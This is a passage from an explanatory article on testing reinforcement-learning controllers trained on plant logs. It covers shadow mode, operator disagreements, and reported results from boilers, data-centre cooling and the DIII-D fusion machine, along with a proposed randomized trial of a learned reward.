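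Experts can also point out missing terms. For example, an operator who reads a formula R containing only tonnes, off-specification minutes and valve moves may ask why it omits fouling.

### Running beside operators

In the next stage, the policy receives live readings and recommends actions, but nobody carries them out. Engineers often call this shadow mode. It is good for finding practical faults, such as missing sensors, impossible valve positions and inputs unlike those in the log.

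Live inputs can differ from the log even when every sensor works. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) trained a fusion experiment's controller on smooth measurements reconstructed after past experiments. Those reconstructions were not available in real time, so the controller used noisier estimates. Shadow mode would show how much a change like this affects the recommendations.

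A test in which the policy only makes recommendations while operators keep control cannot show where the policy's own actions would lead. Suppose a policy always recommends running the reactor one degree hotter than its current temperature. Operators keep the reactor at 175 °C, so the policy recommends 176 °C every hour, which looks harmless. If the policy controlled the reactor, the temperature would reach 186 °C after 11 hours.

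Agreement with operators is a poor measure of a policy. A policy trained on zero rewards may just copy operators, and would then agree with them more often than a policy that had found a real improvement. Disagreements are more useful because an engineer can ask the operator on duty why they acted differently, while they still remember details such as a dirty feed or a noisy pump. The answer may reveal a mistake in the reward, a missing sensor or a better way to run the plant.

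Operators can then start carrying out the recommendations they accept. The learned reward now affects the plant, but a person still checks each action, as operators did for six months at the purification tower in Japan.

### What controllers trained on logs have achieved

The evidence from real equipment is encouraging for offline learning, but does not test learned rewards. Engineers wrote the reward in all three of these cases:

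| | Power-station boilers, 2021 | Data-centre cooling, 2025 | Fusion experiment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1 to 2 years of operation | 15 and 20 months from two server rooms | About 18,000 past experiments |
| Written reward | 80% combustion efficiency, 20% lower nitrogen oxide emissions | Low fan speeds and valve openings, with penalties for heat | Closeness to a target rotation |
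| Who applied the actions | Operators | Software | Software |
| Length of tests | About 1 to 2 hours each | Over 2,000 hours in total | Experiments lasting seconds |
| Reported result | Efficiency up by 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points | Cooling energy down 14 to 21% relative to server energy | Promising control of rotation |

Zhan and colleagues installed DeepThermal, a boiler controller, at four Chinese power stations. Experts set the weights on DeepThermal's safety limits, which covered load, pressure and temperature. Its screen showed each current setting above the recommended one and marked large differences in red and medium ones in yellow. Operators decided what to change. In one test, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99% in about an hour.

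Gains of this size matter, since half a percentage point can save a large generating unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But the researchers compared the highest efficiency during each test with the efficiency at the start. Efficiency varies anyway, so the highest value in an hour will usually be above the first. Without a similar hour under ordinary control for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the controller.

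In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on the logs of a commercial data centre in China. Before using it there, they estimated the performance of candidate policies offline and inspected the actions those policies proposed without applying them. The data centre's managers then let the software control four cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. The software averaged each action with the previous four, which prevented sudden changes.

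In the longest comparison, the learned policy ran four units for 14 days, then the conventional controllers ran them for another 14. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load, and the air supplied to the servers stayed below the 25 °C limit. The 21% saving is less certain because it compares a 24-hour run of the policy in November with conventional control in May. But in a separate November check, energy use fell when the policy took over, while the temperature of the incoming cooling water stayed steady.

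The researchers also multiplied the main temperature penalty by 5 and by 10 on a small test rig with 22 servers. With the original penalty and the two larger ones, cooling energy was 29.7%, 29.4% and 31.0% of server energy at low load, and 26.9%, 27.5% and 26.1% at high load. The temperature stayed within the limit every time. This insensitivity is convenient for engineers, but good performance could not have shown which of the three penalties matched the operators' priorities.

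Claims of large savings need this kind of scrutiny. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that in 2016 Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy from a neural network's recommendations, and that later researchers criticised the claim as hard to reproduce.

The fusion controller ran on DIII-D, a ring-shaped machine in San Diego that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. Sonker and colleagues fitted 25 models to past experiments and used them to train and compare controllers. The best controller had an average tracking error of 29.5, compared with 36.5 for copying past actions. It had no explicit uncertainty penalty, and the researchers found that methods with such penalties were often too cautious. But because they trained and compared controllers in the same models, the comparison would not have exposed an error shared by all 25. As a precaution on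 the real machine, they started from the settings of a past experiment known to be stable.

Other deployments are less relevant. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* describes a controller for the acidity of open algae tanks. The controller learned from a conventional controller's records but kept learning every day on the real tanks. Lademann and colleagues leave offline learning on their factory's heating network to future work.

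The three controllers in the table also worked mainly in fairly steady conditions. DeepThermal's tests took place at set loads, and the fusion data came only from the steady part of each experiment. The start-up controller that Chan and colleagues studied ran only in simulation.

A direct test of a learned reward would compare two policies on the same plant, trained in the same way except that one uses the learned reward and the other uses zeros in its place. Once both policies had passed the earlier checks, one could be selected at random each day to run the plant within the usual limits. Operators would score each day's results without knowing which policy was running. Suppose daily scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the learned reward raises the average by half a point. The test would need about 63 days with each policy, or four months in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting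 that difference, if the days are independent.
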